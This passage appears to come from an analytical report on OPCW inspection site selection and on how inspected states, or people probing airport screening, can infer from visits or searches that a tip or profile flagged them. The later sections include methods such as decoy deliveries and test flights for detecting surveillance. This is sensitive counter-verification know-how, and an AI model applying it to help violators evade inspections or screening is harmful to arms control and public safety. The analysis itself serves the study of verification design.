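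The square roots are a compromise between giving every state the same chance and giving every plant the same chance. Sengupta and Hassan tested the geographic half of the formula against their own goal of maximising the expected number of countries in which inspectors find at least one violation. In the six cases they calculated, the OPCW's formula came within 2 per cent of the best possible result, while equal chances for every state, the rule until 2007, fell 3 to 9 per cent short. Their calculation assumes that every inspection is equally likely to find a violation, so it is little help in judging whether the draw selects the right plants, but it does suggest that favouring small states reduces detection only slightly.

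They also report that the draw for Schedule 3 sites uses the same geographic formula. Small countries therefore have the same advantage there, though the OPCW draws only about ten of those sites a year.

### The caps

The Convention limits how often the same site or state can be drawn. No OCPF site may receive more than two inspections a year. A state's combined Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections in a year may not exceed three plus 5 per cent of the sites it has declared in those two classes, or 20, whichever is lower. If the two states in the example had no other sites, X could receive eight inspections a year and Y three. The limit of 20 applies to any state with 340 or more such sites.

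When a state reaches its cap, the Secretariat passes the surplus inspections to other states in the order of the draw. The caps reduce a plant's chance of inspection most in the countries with the largest chemical industries. A state with 1,000 uninspected plants could receive at most 20 visits a year, so its plants would have an average annual chance of no more than 2 per cent.

A state with an annual cap on inspections can also tell when it will have no more that year. If X has already had its eight inspections, the Secretariat cannot use the ordinary programme to follow up a tip about a ninth plant there until January.

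### Running the draw

*Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015) describes the yearly routine. Secretariat staff check the declarations, ask states about doubtful entries, and run several simulated draws to see how the inspections would spread across pools and regions. They correct the data if necessary, then freeze them. The Director-General runs the program for the official draw and hands the results to the branch that plans the inspections.

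The Secretariat drew the plants for the 2022 inspections on 5 November 2021. A tip that arrived the following February would have come too late to affect which plants were chosen, but because the draw doesn't fix the dates, planners could still have moved up a visit to a plant already on the list. Planners also have to fit visits together. In 2024 they arranged 54 trips on which inspectors visited sites one after another, 42 of them within a single country. When a team visits two plants on one trip, the host has an ordinary explanation for the timing of the second visit.

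The Secretariat also follows guidelines that the members adopted in 2011. It should give priority to plants that it hasn't inspected, leave no more than about eight years between industry inspections in any one state, and visit at least half of the states with inspectable plants each year, preferably 60 per cent. The eight-year guideline could help explain a visit to a state last inspected seven years earlier, but not the choice of a particular plant there.

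### How the draw has performed

The Secretariat has reported on the method's results every year since the method was introduced. The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) covers the inspections planned for 2022, when 42 of the 79 states with inspectable plants (53 per cent) were due to receive at least one industry inspection. This was above the minimum but below the preferred level. The figures assume 162 planned OCPF inspections, as in 2021, although the 2022 budget provided for only 110.

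The pools steered inspections towards the more relevant plants. Sites with scores of 100 or more made up 22 per cent of all inspectable OCPFs and 40 per cent of those in the plan. But these extra inspections reduced the share going to medium-scoring sites. Sites that scored below 10 made up 28 per cent of both the list and the planned inspections. When the OPCW introduced the method, it expected 54 per cent of inspections to go to the highest-scoring group and 16 per cent to the lowest.

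Inside a pool, the score made very little difference. The Secretariat concluded that A15 has no significant impact on which plants the draw selects within a pool, and illustrated this with pool A, which supplies about 70 per cent of all OCPF inspections:

| A15 score | Plants in pool A, 2022 | Planned inspections from pool A, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 14% | 25% |
| 10 to under 100 | 49% | 33% |
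| 100 or more | 37% | 42% |

High-scoring plants were drawn for inspection slightly more often than expected from their number. The lowest-scoring plants were drawn much more often than expected, which is the opposite of what a relevance score should achieve. The pattern was almost the same in 2021.

Geography affects a plant's chance of being drawn more than relevance does. In the worked example of the formulas, a plant in X has a chance of about 0.4 per cent per draw with a score of 1 and 1.2 per cent with a score of 100, so a hundredfold difference in score only triples the chance. Moving a plant from X to Y multiplies it by seven. The Secretariat also fills pool A state by state, so a small country's best plant may get into the pool with a low score by world standards, and it then takes a large geographic share. An inspectorate that wants to estimate the cover at a plant should therefore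 look at the plant's country and pool before its exact score.

The West had most of the plants when the negotiators argued over the draw. By November 2021 the Asian group of states had 59 per cent of the inspectable OCPFs, and Western Europe and its associated states had 31 per cent. The formula gave the Asian group a smaller share of the planned inspections, 51 per cent, and gave the Western group 32 per cent.

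The yearly notes describe planned inspections, some of which may not take place. The OPCW planned 169 OCPF inspections for 2020 and 162 for 2021, but during the pandemic it made only 82 industry inspections of all kinds in 2020 and 80 in 2021. Every plant's real chance of a visit therefore fell below what the formula gave. A targeted inspection in those years would have had much less cover than one in 2019, when the OPCW made 241 industry inspections.

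Since then the programme has mostly recovered. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 industry inspections in 39 states in 2025, including 130 at OCPFs and ten at Schedule 3 sites. The OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. But the Director-General warned that poor security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several states might prevent the OPCW from completing the 2026 plan.

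Inspectors took and analysed samples in only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024, so a team that brought sampling equipment because of a tip would stand out even at a plant with a high chance of selection. Requests to correct paperwork are much less noticeable, since inspectors recommended adding information to the declarations in 108 cases.

### The shrinking supply of uninspected plants

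A first inspection moves a plant permanently into pool D, so small countries soon run out of uninspected plants. By 2022 more than half of the 79 states had none left in pool A, and three-quarters had three or fewer. The Secretariat expected another 15 states to have few or none within a few years, leaving only four or five with many.

In most countries, a visit to an OCPF will increasingly be a repeat visit. The Director-General set aside 5 per cent of inspections for repeats from 2005 to 2011 and 20 per cent in 2015, when 34 of 169 planned inspections were repeats. The plan for 2022 had 16 repeats out of 162.

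Plants in this pool are less likely to be drawn again soon after an inspection. A plant inspected two years ago has its A15 score multiplied by 0.2, and in 2019, after some states complained about quick repeat inspections, the Secretariat changed the method to make them even rarer, though still possible. Both measures make it hard to use the draw as cover for following up a tip about a plant inspected last year.

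Some states might welcome a larger share of repeat inspections, since it would spread inspections among more countries. It would also improve cover for intelligence-prompted inspections at plants that inspectors have already visited. But with a fixed budget, each extra repeat means one fewer inspection of the never-inspected plants, most of which are in a few large countries.

### Could a state calculate its own plants' chances?

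A government can work out its own plants' A15 scores exactly because it supplied the data, it knows when inspectors last came, and the OPCW has published the formula. It can then rank its uninspected plants and sort them into pools A, B and C. The approved budget gives the total number of inspections.

A state can't turn its own points into shares without the other states' points, which it doesn't have. The geographic points are fairly easy to estimate. Sengupta and Hassan had the number of inspectable sites in each of 77 states from an OPCW report, although those figures didn't separate the sites into the present pools. The technical points are harder to estimate because they depend on how thousands of foreign plants scored. The yearly notes help a little. In 2022, for instance, the median score was 55 in pool A, 9 in pool B and 1 in pool C.

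A government with a large chemical industry can avoid most of this work by looking at its own inspection record. Suppose that it has 120 uninspected plants, 40 in each pool, and has received about five first inspections a year. That is realistic, since states with between 105 and 160 inspectable plants were due to receive two to nine OCPF inspections in 2022. If its inspections follow the 85/10/5 split, its plants have roughly these chances:

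| Pool | Expected inspections a year | Average chance for one plant |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.25 | 11%, or once in 9 years |
| B | 0.5 | 1.3%, or once in 80 years |
| C | 0.25 | 0.6%, or once in 160 years |

Ten years of records would contain about 50 visits, enough to estimate the yearly average to within about 15 per cent. A small country inspected once every three years would have records of only three or four visits, and would do better to use the formula.

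Several things would make the estimate inaccurate. The Director-General reviews the pools' percentages every year, capped states pass on their surplus, and staff may correct the data shortly before the draw. Declarations can also be wrong. In 2024, inspectors arrived at three OCPFs that turned out not to be open to inspection. These uncertainties might plausibly double or halve a plant's estimated chance, but they are small compared with the 17-fold gap between pools A and C.

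So a state can estimate reasonably well how often its plants will be drawn, even without seeing the draw. In the example, it should expect an inspection at one of its 40 pool C plants about every four years, and such a visit need not alarm it. If inspectors come to the one pool C plant where it is hiding something, it will judge that visit against a chance of one in 160 a year.

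## Why do states' own nominations play no part in the chemical draw?

Under the Convention, member states' proposals are supposed to influence the random draw of OCPFs, but they play no part because the members have never agreed on how to make them.

Paragraph 11(c) of the treaty's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, provides for "proposals by States Parties on a basis to be agreed upon". No other provision in the nuclear or chemical agreements comes closer to letting one state's suspicions about another influence a random draw. A government with a tip about a declared plant could have used this provision to raise the plant's chance of a visit without accusing anybody.

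### A deadline without a fallback

Paragraph 25 gave the members until their annual conference in the third year of the treaty, which took effect in 1997, to decide the basis for nominations. If the members did not decide how to divide inspections between plants that handle phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine and all the others, the Secretariat would use its own judgement, but the treaty had no such fallback for nominations. OCPF inspections were due to begin in the fourth year unless the members chose otherwise. The Secretariat could therefore start drawing plants without nominations, and any state that disliked them could keep them out by not agreeing.

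In 2011 the OPCW intended the current method to last only until its members agreed on a definitive one. The OPCW still called the method interim in March 2023, the latest clear confirmation. The members could have reached an agreement since then, but nominations probably still play no part in the draw in 2026.

### The Swiss and American proposal

Switzerland and the United States worked out a way to count nominations. An unclassified cable, US Embassy The Hague's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2004), describes a workshop on 5 February 2004 at which an American expert, James Bradley, explained the method to other delegations. The embassy was promoting the proposal, so its judgment that the workshop succeeded deserves some caution, but it also reported the objections.

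Bradley's method combined three sets of points. The geographic points depended on the number of plants in each country, and moved inspections from countries with small chemical industries towards those with larger ones. The Secretariat would spread another 100 points over the plants, with at most 5 per cent on any one plant and 15 per cent on any one country. Each member state could also spread 100 points of its own over plants as it liked, and the method would average all the states' submissions. If only one of 25 participating states chose a particular plant and gave it all 100 points, that plant's average would be 4.

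One of Bradley's two case studies was on collusion, in which several states coordinate their nominations against plants in one country. Bradley found that a small colluding group would have little effect if many states submitted nominations, but could have a substantial effect if few did. The proposal therefore gave the averaged points their full weight only if at least 25 states submitted nominations.

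A rough calculation suggests that 25 submitting states is a fairly weak safeguard. Suppose that nominations determine a third of the draw and that the OPCW makes 127 OCPF inspections a year, as in its 2011 budget. If five of 25 submitting states put all their points on one country, they control a fifth of the nomination points and send it eight or nine inspections a year. With 100 submitting states, the same five could send it about two. The treaty's cap on inspections would limit the effect on small countries, since a state with 20 declared sites can receive at most four OCPF and Schedule 3 inspections combined a year.

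Getting even 25 states to take part might have been difficult, because there were about 4,000 inspectable plants and a government that wanted to judge them all would have had to obtain and read every declaration. The Americans suggested that small governments follow a simple rule instead. A state could give its points to the phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine sites in the five countries on its borders, give them to the ten countries with the most plants, or copy the Secretariat's points.

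To show how this might work, the American delegation handed out a trial form. Filling it in committed no one to anything, but only 15 of the roughly 45 people present handed in a completed copy. Some had chosen phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine plants in a regional group, while others had listed countries of interest. The delegation calculated the results and sent them to the Western group of states five days later.

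These rules would have saved governments work, but nominations made by rule are not based on intelligence. They would have helped with cover only indirectly. If many states had spread their points by broad rules, thousands of plants would have received a few points each, and the occasional nomination based on a tip would have stood out less.

### Why the proposal met resistance

In the afternoon session, Italy expressed strong concerns that the process would become politicised if the Secretariat and member states could assign points against individual countries. Italy belonged to the Western group, which during the treaty negotiations had favoured using states' knowledge, so by 2004 the disagreement no longer followed the earlier division between groups.

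Brazil insisted that any method respect the Convention's annex on confidentiality. The embassy did not record what information Brazil wanted to protect. Declarations can contain commercial secrets, and under a serious system of nominations many more governments would have studied them. But the treaty already lets any member ask for the basic list of OCPFs, with each site's name, address, owner and main activities, so a state could nominate a plant by name without seeing anything more.

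India was the most vocal critic of the proposal, which drew a country first and then a plant within it. India questioned both this order and the use of all three factors, especially geography, at both stages. The objection matters for nominations too, because a nomination against one plant would have made its country more likely to be drawn, and so raised the chances of every other plant there. At the second stage, it would have favoured the nominated plant over the others.

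Some delegates thoroughly disliked the existing method, the Secretariat's relevance score, and nobody claimed that it met the treaty's requirements. But the delegates asked the Secretariat to work out how much money and staff time the Swiss and American method would require, and agreed only to discuss that method further. They also asked Bradley about confidentiality, but there is no record of whether anyone asked if a nomination might expose a source.

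Members still wanted inspections directed at more relevant plants, and said so at a review conference in 2008. The US State Department (2009) prepared its delegation for consultations that April on the previous year's OCPF inspection results, fuller OCPF declarations, and concentration limits for certain Schedule 2 chemicals. Two years later, the diplomats leading the talks on site selection recommended better targeting without asking states to declare more information. The resulting system of pools needed neither nominations nor new data. In 2023 the OPCW judged that the system was meeting its goals, so members who want better targeting now have less reason to reopen the argument over paragraph 11(c).

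A government could try to get around the deadlock by giving its tip to the Secretariat. Paragraph 11(b) covers information "available to the Technical Secretariat" about a plant's characteristics and activities, and that wording is not limited to what the state has declared. But the present score does not take tips into account, and states that objected to open nominations are unlikely to accept private ones.

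### How much could one nomination do?

A simplified version of the method shows how much influence a single state might have had. It draws plants in one step rather than two, gives nominations a third of the total weight, and makes 127 independent draws a year. One state nominates the suspect plant and no other state does. If *N* states submit nominations and the suspicious state puts a fraction *f* of its points on the plant, the nomination alone gives the plant this chance of at least one selection in a year:

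P = 1 − (1 − *f*/3*N*)¹²⁷

With 25 states and all the points on one plant, the nomination is worth 4 per cent of the nomination points, or 1.33 per cent of each draw. Over 127 draws this adds up to 82 per cent. The chance falls quickly as more states take part or as the nominating state spreads its points:

| States submitting | All points on one plant | Points spread over 10 plants | Points spread over 50 plants |
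|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 82% | 16% | 3.3% |
| 50 | 57% | 8% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 35% | 4% | 0.8% |

The proposal reduced the weight of nominations when fewer than 25 states took part. If the reduction was proportional to the number of states, a single state's influence would stay the same as with 25 states, however few took part, and it could achieve at most 82 per cent in this example.

As the table shows, a nominating state can make a visit very likely by using its whole yearly allowance on one plant, but it then has nothing left for a second tip. It also has to submit its nomination before the yearly draw, and even with an 82 per cent chance of a visit, the inspectors may never come. The safeguard against collusion makes this worse, because the more states take part, the less influence each one's information has.

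Averaging would largely hide which state had nominated the plant. The inspected state would see only a combined figure, or no figure at all if the OPCW kept the points secret. But the Secretariat would still have the individual forms, which would show which governments suspected which plants, and any intelligence service would want to obtain them.

Averaging would do much less to hide that some state had singled the plant out. If the OPCW had published the averages, and 25 states had taken part, a score of exactly 4 for an obscure plant would have looked very much as if one state had given it its entire allowance. Even if the averages were secret, the inspected state could still compare the visit with the chance of inspection its own declarations implied. Under the present method, a plant in the lowest pool might expect a visit once in 160 years. A nomination that gave it an 82 per cent chance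 of a visit in a given year would make a visit that year about 130 times as likely.

The state would see only the visit, not that 82 per cent, and would have to allow for other explanations. A hostile neighbour might have nominated the plant out of spite, or a distant government might have included it under some broad rule. But a rule that covered 50 plants would add only about 3 percentage points to each plant's yearly chance of a visit, so it would be a weak explanation for a visit to any particular plant. Overlapping rules from several states would be a better explanation.

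### Demanding an inspection openly

Because nominations don't count, a government that wants to act on a tip under the Convention has to be more open about it. It can start by asking the other state for an explanation. Under Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the other state has ten days to answer. It can also demand a challenge inspection, with or without asking first. The two routes would have differed in almost every respect:

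| | Visit after a nomination, as proposed | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Where inspectors can go | Declared OCPFs above the inspection threshold | Any place under the other state's control |
| When the request takes effect | At the next yearly draw, if the plant comes up | Immediately, unless the Executive Council blocks it |
| Notice | At least 120 hours before the team reaches the plant | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the country |
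| Length of the inspection | Up to 24 hours, unless both sides extend it | Up to 84 hours, unless both sides extend it |
| Who knows which state asked | The Secretariat | The Secretariat, the Executive Council and the inspected state |

The Executive Council is the body of member states that oversees the OPCW between conferences. It has 12 hours to stop an inspection it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope, and three-quarters of its members must vote to do so.

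The Director-General passes the request to the inspected state, along with the information behind the concern. The requesting state need only supply what is "appropriate", which presumably lets it hold back its most sensitive material. But the Convention also forbids unfounded requests, so a government that withholds too much to protect its source risks looking as if it has no case.

The request also reveals how precise the information is. The treaty's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires the requesting state to mark the site as specifically as possible, with coordinates to the nearest second if it can. A second of latitude is about 30 metres. A line drawn tightly around one storage building shows that somebody knew which building to look for. The requesting state could ask for the whole industrial estate instead, but that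 would mean a larger area to search and a longer argument about access.

At an OCPF, a challenge inspection may not be much faster than a routine one. The treaty has quicker procedures for "declared facilities", but its definition of them excludes OCPFs. If the two sides disagree about the boundary of the site, the host can wait up to 108 hours after the team enters the country before giving access. With the minimum 12 hours' notice, that makes 120 hours, the same as the notice for a routine OCPF inspection. In a challenge inspection, however, the host must start recording the vehicles that leave the site within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, and the inspectors begin watching the exits themselves when they reach the boundary. A routine inspection gives the host five days to remove material without anyone monitoring the exits.

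Once inside, the inspectors may be able to hide which building the tip was about. To protect sensitive buildings, the host can use "random selective access", which limits the inspectors to a certain number or percentage of the buildings. Despite the name, the inspectors choose which ones, so they can include the suspect building among several others.

After the inspection, the Council also examines whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for one and, if it did, whether it should pay some of the cost. A government whose tip turns up nothing may therefore have to defend its request.

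No state seems to have requested a challenge inspection yet. In 2003 the members asked the Secretariat to stay ready for one, and it was still reporting on its readiness in July 2025 (OPCW, *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, 2025).

The risk to intelligence sources is only one possible reason for this. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested an inspection in April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes on Syria. Those governments had already publicly accused Syria, so a wish to hide their suspicions cannot explain why they did not request one.

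## What can an inspected state infer from being chosen?

A government can estimate how likely it is that a tip prompted a particular visit if it can estimate three things: how often its plants come up in a random draw, how likely it thought a tip was before the inspectors came, and how likely inspectors are to come if they have a tip.

In the hypothetical case of the state with 100 declared sites, suppose that the inspectorate chooses sites for its ten visits a year at random, with each site equally likely to be chosen. The state is hiding a forbidden production line at one site and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the inspectorate will get a tip about it this year. Suppose also that inspectors always visit a site when they have a tip about it.

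In 1,000 such years, there would be a tip in 50, and inspectors would visit the site every time. In the other 950, they would draw the site by chance in 95. A state that has just had a visit knows that it is in one of these 145 years. There was a tip in 50 of them, or 34 per cent. The draw would have picked the site in about five of those 50 years anyway, so the chance that the tip caused the visit is slightly lower, at 31 per cent.

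### The selection ratio

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer for any numbers. Let T mean that there is a tip about the site and S that inspectors select it, and let P(S | T) be the probability of S if T is true. The probability of a tip and a selection together is P(T) × P(S | T). The probability of a selection without a tip is P(no T) × P(S | no T). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds of a tip once the state knows that inspectors have selected the site:

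P(T | S) / P(no T | S) = [P(T) / P(no T)] × [P(S | T) / P(S | no T)]

The first bracket on the right is the odds, before the visit, that there was a tip. The second is the selection ratio, or how many times more likely a visit is with a tip than without one. Its denominator, the chance of a visit without a tip, is the site's base rate. The odds of a tip after the visit are the earlier odds times the selection ratio.

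With ten visits among 100 sites, the base rate is 10 per cent. A tip makes a visit certain, so the selection ratio is 1/0.1, or 10. A 5 per cent suspicion is odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying by 10 gives odds of 10 to 19, which is 34 per cent again.

The chemical inspectorate selects a much smaller share of its plants. Its 2011 budget covered 127 inspections a year for about 4,000 plants, so the average base rate was 3.2 per cent and the selection ratio for a tip that guaranteed a visit was about 31. After a visit, the same 5 per cent suspicion would have risen to 62 per cent. Rare random inspections therefore give poor cover, because a visit to any one plant is hard to attribute to chance.

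| Base rate | Selection ratio | Suspicion was 1% | Suspicion was 5% | Suspicion was 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 2 | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 10% a year | 10 | 9% | 34% | 71% |
| 3.2% a year | 31 | 24% | 62% | 89% |
| 0.6% a year | 160 | 62% | 89% | 98% |

In the earlier example of a state with 120 uninspected plants, the base rate was roughly 10 per cent for plants in the top pool and 0.6 per cent for those in the bottom pool. A government that hid something at a bottom-pool plant would have good reason to believe there had been a leak after a single visit, even if it had thought one very unlikely before.

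A modest increase in inspections, such as the one the OPCW (2025) approved for 2027, makes little difference. If about 65 per cent of industry inspections go to the roughly 4,400 plants in the largest class, as in 2025, the extra visits would lower the final suspicion in the 5 per cent case from about 63 to 60 per cent.

The state's own errors matter more. If its estimate of the base rate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the 62 per cent could be anywhere from 45 to 77 per cent. The starting suspicion is even harder to estimate, since it depends on how many people know the secret and whether any of them has recently left the country. The calculation also covers tips of every kind. If the state thinks a satellite, an intercepted call and an informant are equally likely sources, a 62 per cent chance of a tip means only a 21 per cent chance of an informant.

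Even a weak suspicion of a leak may be enough for a government to act on. Questioning forty people and moving a production line could do it far less harm than being caught, so it need not think a leak more likely than not before it starts looking for one.

A state can also learn from a year without a visit. If inspectors always follow up a tip in the same year, a state that is not visited can conclude that they had none. If they follow up only half their tips, a year without a visit at the site with a 10 per cent base rate lowers the state's suspicion of a tip from 5 to about 3 per cent, so the state can be less certain that there was none.

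### Why a violator learns more than an onlooker

Suppose that each of 4,000 plants has a 3 per cent chance of selection every year, and that one year's draw doesn't affect the next. The chance that a particular plant comes up in at least three years out of five is

10 × 0.03³ × 0.97² + 5 × 0.03⁴ × 0.97 + 0.03⁵ ≈ 0.00026

or about 1 in 3,900. That sounds like proof of something. But with 4,000 plants, luck alone should produce about one such run every five years, and it would produce two or more about 28 per cent of the time. An outside analyst who went through the full list of inspections and found one plant with three visits could conclude very little.

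The government that is hiding something at that plant is in a different position. It knew which plant mattered before it looked at the list, so it can ignore the other 3,999. The probability that random selection would pick this particular plant three times is 1 in 3,900, so the government would be foolish to attribute three inspections there to chance.

An onlooker and the violator can already infer very different things after one visit. Suppose that inspectors make 127 random visits in a year and one more because of a tip. An onlooker who has the list and knows that one visit was special, but knows nothing about the plants, has a 1 in 128 chance of picking it out. The violator sees inspectors at its guilty plant and, if it had put the chance of a tip at 5 per cent beforehand, can now put it at 62 per cent. An inspectorate therefore has to judge its cover by how its visits would look to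 the violator, which knows where the secret is, and not by whether they would look random to a statistician.

An inspected state knows what it is hiding, so it can infer more from a notice of inspection than an outsider could. In Iraq in the 1990s, inspectors who wanted to fly to a distant undeclared site had to give 15 hours' notice so that Iraq could stand down its air defences. According to Tucker, they tried to conceal the destination by declaring a large block of airspace for the helicopter. The notice still gave the Iraqis useful clues, particularly when they were worried about a certain secret facility inside the block, where anyone else might have seen hundreds of possible targets.

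The advantage shrinks when a state has several secrets. A government with forbidden work at three plants, each with a 3.2 per cent base rate, has about a 9 per cent chance of a random visit to at least one of them in a year. If its 5 per cent suspicion is spread evenly across them, a visit to one raises the suspicion about that plant to about 35 per cent, rather than 62. A government that is hiding nothing might wonder whether a false tip prompted a visit, but it has no forbidden work to move.

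### Learning from repeated selection

Airport screening is the best-studied case of people trying to find out whether a selection system has singled them out. In 1999 the United States introduced a computer system, then called CAPS, that scored passengers against a secret profile of a likely terrorist. Those with the highest scores were searched more thoroughly, as was a small share of other passengers chosen at random. An inspectorate that combines inspections prompted by intelligence with random ones selects its targets in a similar way.

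Passengers could tell when they were searched, even though they could not see their scores. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) cites Charles Simonyi, a Microsoft executive whose hand luggage security staff completely unpacked on trip after trip. He eventually realised that staff were singling him out rather than applying especially tight security to everyone.

Martonosi (2005), in *An Operations Research Approach to Aviation Security*, applies Bayes' rule to this situation. Suppose that a passenger puts the chance that the profile has flagged him at *C*, that staff always search flagged passengers, and that they also search a fraction *r* of the others at random. After *n* searches in a row, the chance that the profile has flagged him is

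*C* / (*C* + (1 − *C*)*r*ⁿ)

This is the inspected state's calculation, with *C* as the starting suspicion and *r* as the base rate. If *C* is 50 per cent and *r* is 20 per cent, the passenger's suspicion rises to 83 per cent after one search and 96 per cent after two. At a chemical plant with a 3.2 per cent base rate, visits in two successive years would raise a 5 per cent suspicion to 98 per cent, if a tip would have brought the inspectors both times.

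Chakrabarti and Strauss were more interested in what terrorists could learn from *not* being searched. In the scheme they describe, a group sends members on ordinary flights without weapons. If security staff single out one member, the group tries another, until it finds somebody who gets through several times without being flagged. That person then carries out the attack.

To see how well this would work, they compared two systems that each search 8 per cent of passengers thoroughly. One picks all of them at random. The other picks 6 per cent by profile and 2 per cent at random. They assumed that a thorough search catches an armed terrorist 75 per cent of the time and ordinary screening 25 per cent of the time. The random system then catches

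0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 25% = 29%

of attackers. Against somebody whom the profile never flags, the second system catches only

0.02 × 75% + 0.98 × 25% = 26%

The profile is therefore worth having only if its chance of flagging the actual attacker is above 6 per cent.

No group can make endless test flights to be certain whether the profile will flag a member, so Chakrabarti and Strauss used a computer simulation to find how many flights would be enough. They gave terrorists higher average scores than other passengers, put 75 other people on each test flight, and simulated 7,000 attacks for each set of scores and each number of flights. The profile compared each person's score only with those of others on the same flight, so someone could escape it once by luck. After four unflagged trips, the profiling system did worse than the random one. After six, the profile was useless, and making it more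 accurate hardly changed the number of flights needed.

### The reply to *Carnival Booth*

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, accept that terrorists can test such a system but doubt that it helps them as much as this. Their model differs from the earlier one in four assumptions:

| | Chakrabarti and Strauss | Martonosi and Barnett |
|---|---|---|
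| Recruits | As many as the group needs | Perhaps only a few |
| Ratings within a group | Independent of one another | Possibly linked, if the authorities know who associates with whom |
| A person's status | Can change with the other passengers on a flight | Stays the same, so one unflagged trip proves a low rating |
| Willingness to attack | Whatever the odds | Only if the chance of success is high enough |

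Most of the disagreement comes from the last of these. Martonosi and Barnett describe a lone terrorist who will attack only if he has at least a 25 per cent chance of success. Ordinary screening would catch him 20 per cent of the time and a thorough search 85 per cent of the time. The profile has a 60 per cent chance of flagging him for a thorough search, and there are no random searches. If he attacks without a test flight, his chance of success is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80%, or 41 per cent, so he attacks.

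If the attacker takes a test flight first, there is a 60 per cent chance that staff search him thoroughly. He then knows that the profile has flagged him and that an attack would have only a 15 per cent chance of success, so he gives up. If staff don't search him thoroughly, he attacks with an 80 per cent chance of success. His overall chance of success is 0.4 × 80%, or 32 per cent, which is lower than if he had never tested the system.

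Martonosi's thesis proves that, in this model, testing never makes an attack more likely to succeed for a lone terrorist or for a group whose members all have the same rating. If the members' ratings are independent, testing can help or hurt the group. In one example with five members, testing raises the chance of a successful attack from 71 to 79 per cent. In another, where the profile is better at flagging terrorists, it lowers the chance from 56 per cent to zero, because the group no longer thinks the plan worth trying. The second result is rather artificial, because the model makes a group that considers testing choose between testing and giving up. A real group could skip the test flights and attack with its 56 per cent chance.

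Even in the simpler example, the terrorist benefits from the test flight. He avoids an attack that would probably have failed, and if he does attack, his chance of success is 80 per cent instead of 41. There are fewer successful attacks because he is better informed and bad news deters him. Martonosi and Barnett concede that nobody knows the important numbers. Earlier researchers had estimated that the profile would flag 90 to 96 per cent of terrorists, but on 11 September 2001 it flagged only six of the 19 hijackers, or 32 per cent. They conclude that neither the supporters nor the critics of profiling have made a persuasive case.

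A government that infers from an inspection that it has been found out may abandon the forbidden work. For the arms-control inspectorate, the treaty has then worked, much as Martonosi and Barnett would hope. But the intelligence service that supplied the tip may still lose its source, because the government can look for the informant whether or not it gives up the project. Martonosi and Barnett's argument about deterrence therefore does not reassure a service that is deciding whether to share a tip.

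An inspected state also gets its evidence much more slowly. A terrorist group can take four flights in a month, whereas a plant with a 3 per cent annual chance of a random visit has an 89 per cent chance of going four years without one. The state could learn faster by using a decoy, for example by staging a suspicious but harmless delivery at a quiet plant and seeing whether inspectors come. They would find nothing wrong, but their arrival would be strong evidence that somebody was watching, since a random visit that year would be unlikely.

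Chakrabarti and Strauss recommend hiding from passengers that the screening system has flagged them. For instance, a metal detector could be combined with an X-ray machine that an officer can switch on discreetly. An inspectorate can't hide its selection of a state in this way, because the state sees every visit.

More random selection would help only modestly, at least at airports. Martonosi averaged her model's results over a wide range of values for every input. Raising the share of random searches from zero to 20 per cent reduced the average chance of a successful attack from about 38 to 31 per cent. That average gives equal weight to likely and unlikely combinations of values, and it measures how many attacks succeed rather than how well random searches hide the profile. Her formula shows that they also hide it poorly. Even if a fifth of ordinary passengers are searched at random, a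 passenger who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the profile has flagged him should raise that to 83 per cent after one search.

### Clues that a random choice of site leaves open

The inspected state can keep updating its odds that there was a tip after it learns which site was chosen. For each later detail of the visit, it can multiply those odds by the chance of seeing that detail if there was a tip, divided by the chance of seeing it if there was none.

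In the example with 100 sites, the state put the probability that a tip had prompted the inspection at 34 per cent when the inspectors arrived. The table shows how one further observation might change that estimate. The chances of each observation after a tip are invented. The chances without a tip assume a random date for the visit and the OPCW's sampling rate in 2024, except for the chance that an ordinary team asks for the storage building, which is also invented.

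| What the state sees | Chance with a tip | Chance without a tip | Ratio | New suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors come within two weeks after a secret delivery | 50% | 4% | 13 | 87% |
| They take samples | 50% | 3% | 17 | 90% |
| They ask to see the storage building | 90% | 5% | 18 | 90% |
| They leave without asking to see it | 10% | 95% | 0.1 | 5% |

Any of the first three would do more to reveal the tip than the choice of site did. The state should not multiply them all together, because a team that asks for the building is also more likely to take samples in it. As the last row shows, if the inspectors leave without asking for the building, the state's suspicion falls back to where it started, but they have not checked the tip.

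Even when sites are drawn at random, the date of an inspection can suggest that a tip prompted it. The state can compare the date with its own record of deliveries, tests and staff departures. Inspectors don't have that record, so they may not know that they have arrived two days after an engineer went missing. Drawing dates at random as well solves this problem only if the inspectors can wait until the drawn date to act on the tip.

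The makeup of an inspection team can reveal the purpose of a visit, because inspectors are specialists and the host can often tell what they specialise in. UNMOVIC found it hard to recruit chemical process engineers, fermenter experts, munitions specialists and missile engineers with the right experience, and the few people who had worked on producing and weaponising chemical or biological agents came from very few countries. A fermenter expert on a visit to a fertiliser plant would be hard to explain. UNMOVIC put more emphasis than its predecessor on teams that mixed several disciplines. If every team includes a fermenter expert, the host learns nothing from seeing one, though UNMOVIC doesn't describe mixed teams as a way to hide the purpose of a visit.

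Team size can also be a clue. UNSCOM's teams ranged from three people to more than 50, and Tucker advises keeping them small unless they need complex equipment that takes many technicians to run. A large team therefore suggests a special search even before the inspection begins. In Iraq, the chief inspector also explained the mission's purpose to officials at the first meeting, so a vague or unusual explanation could attract attention.

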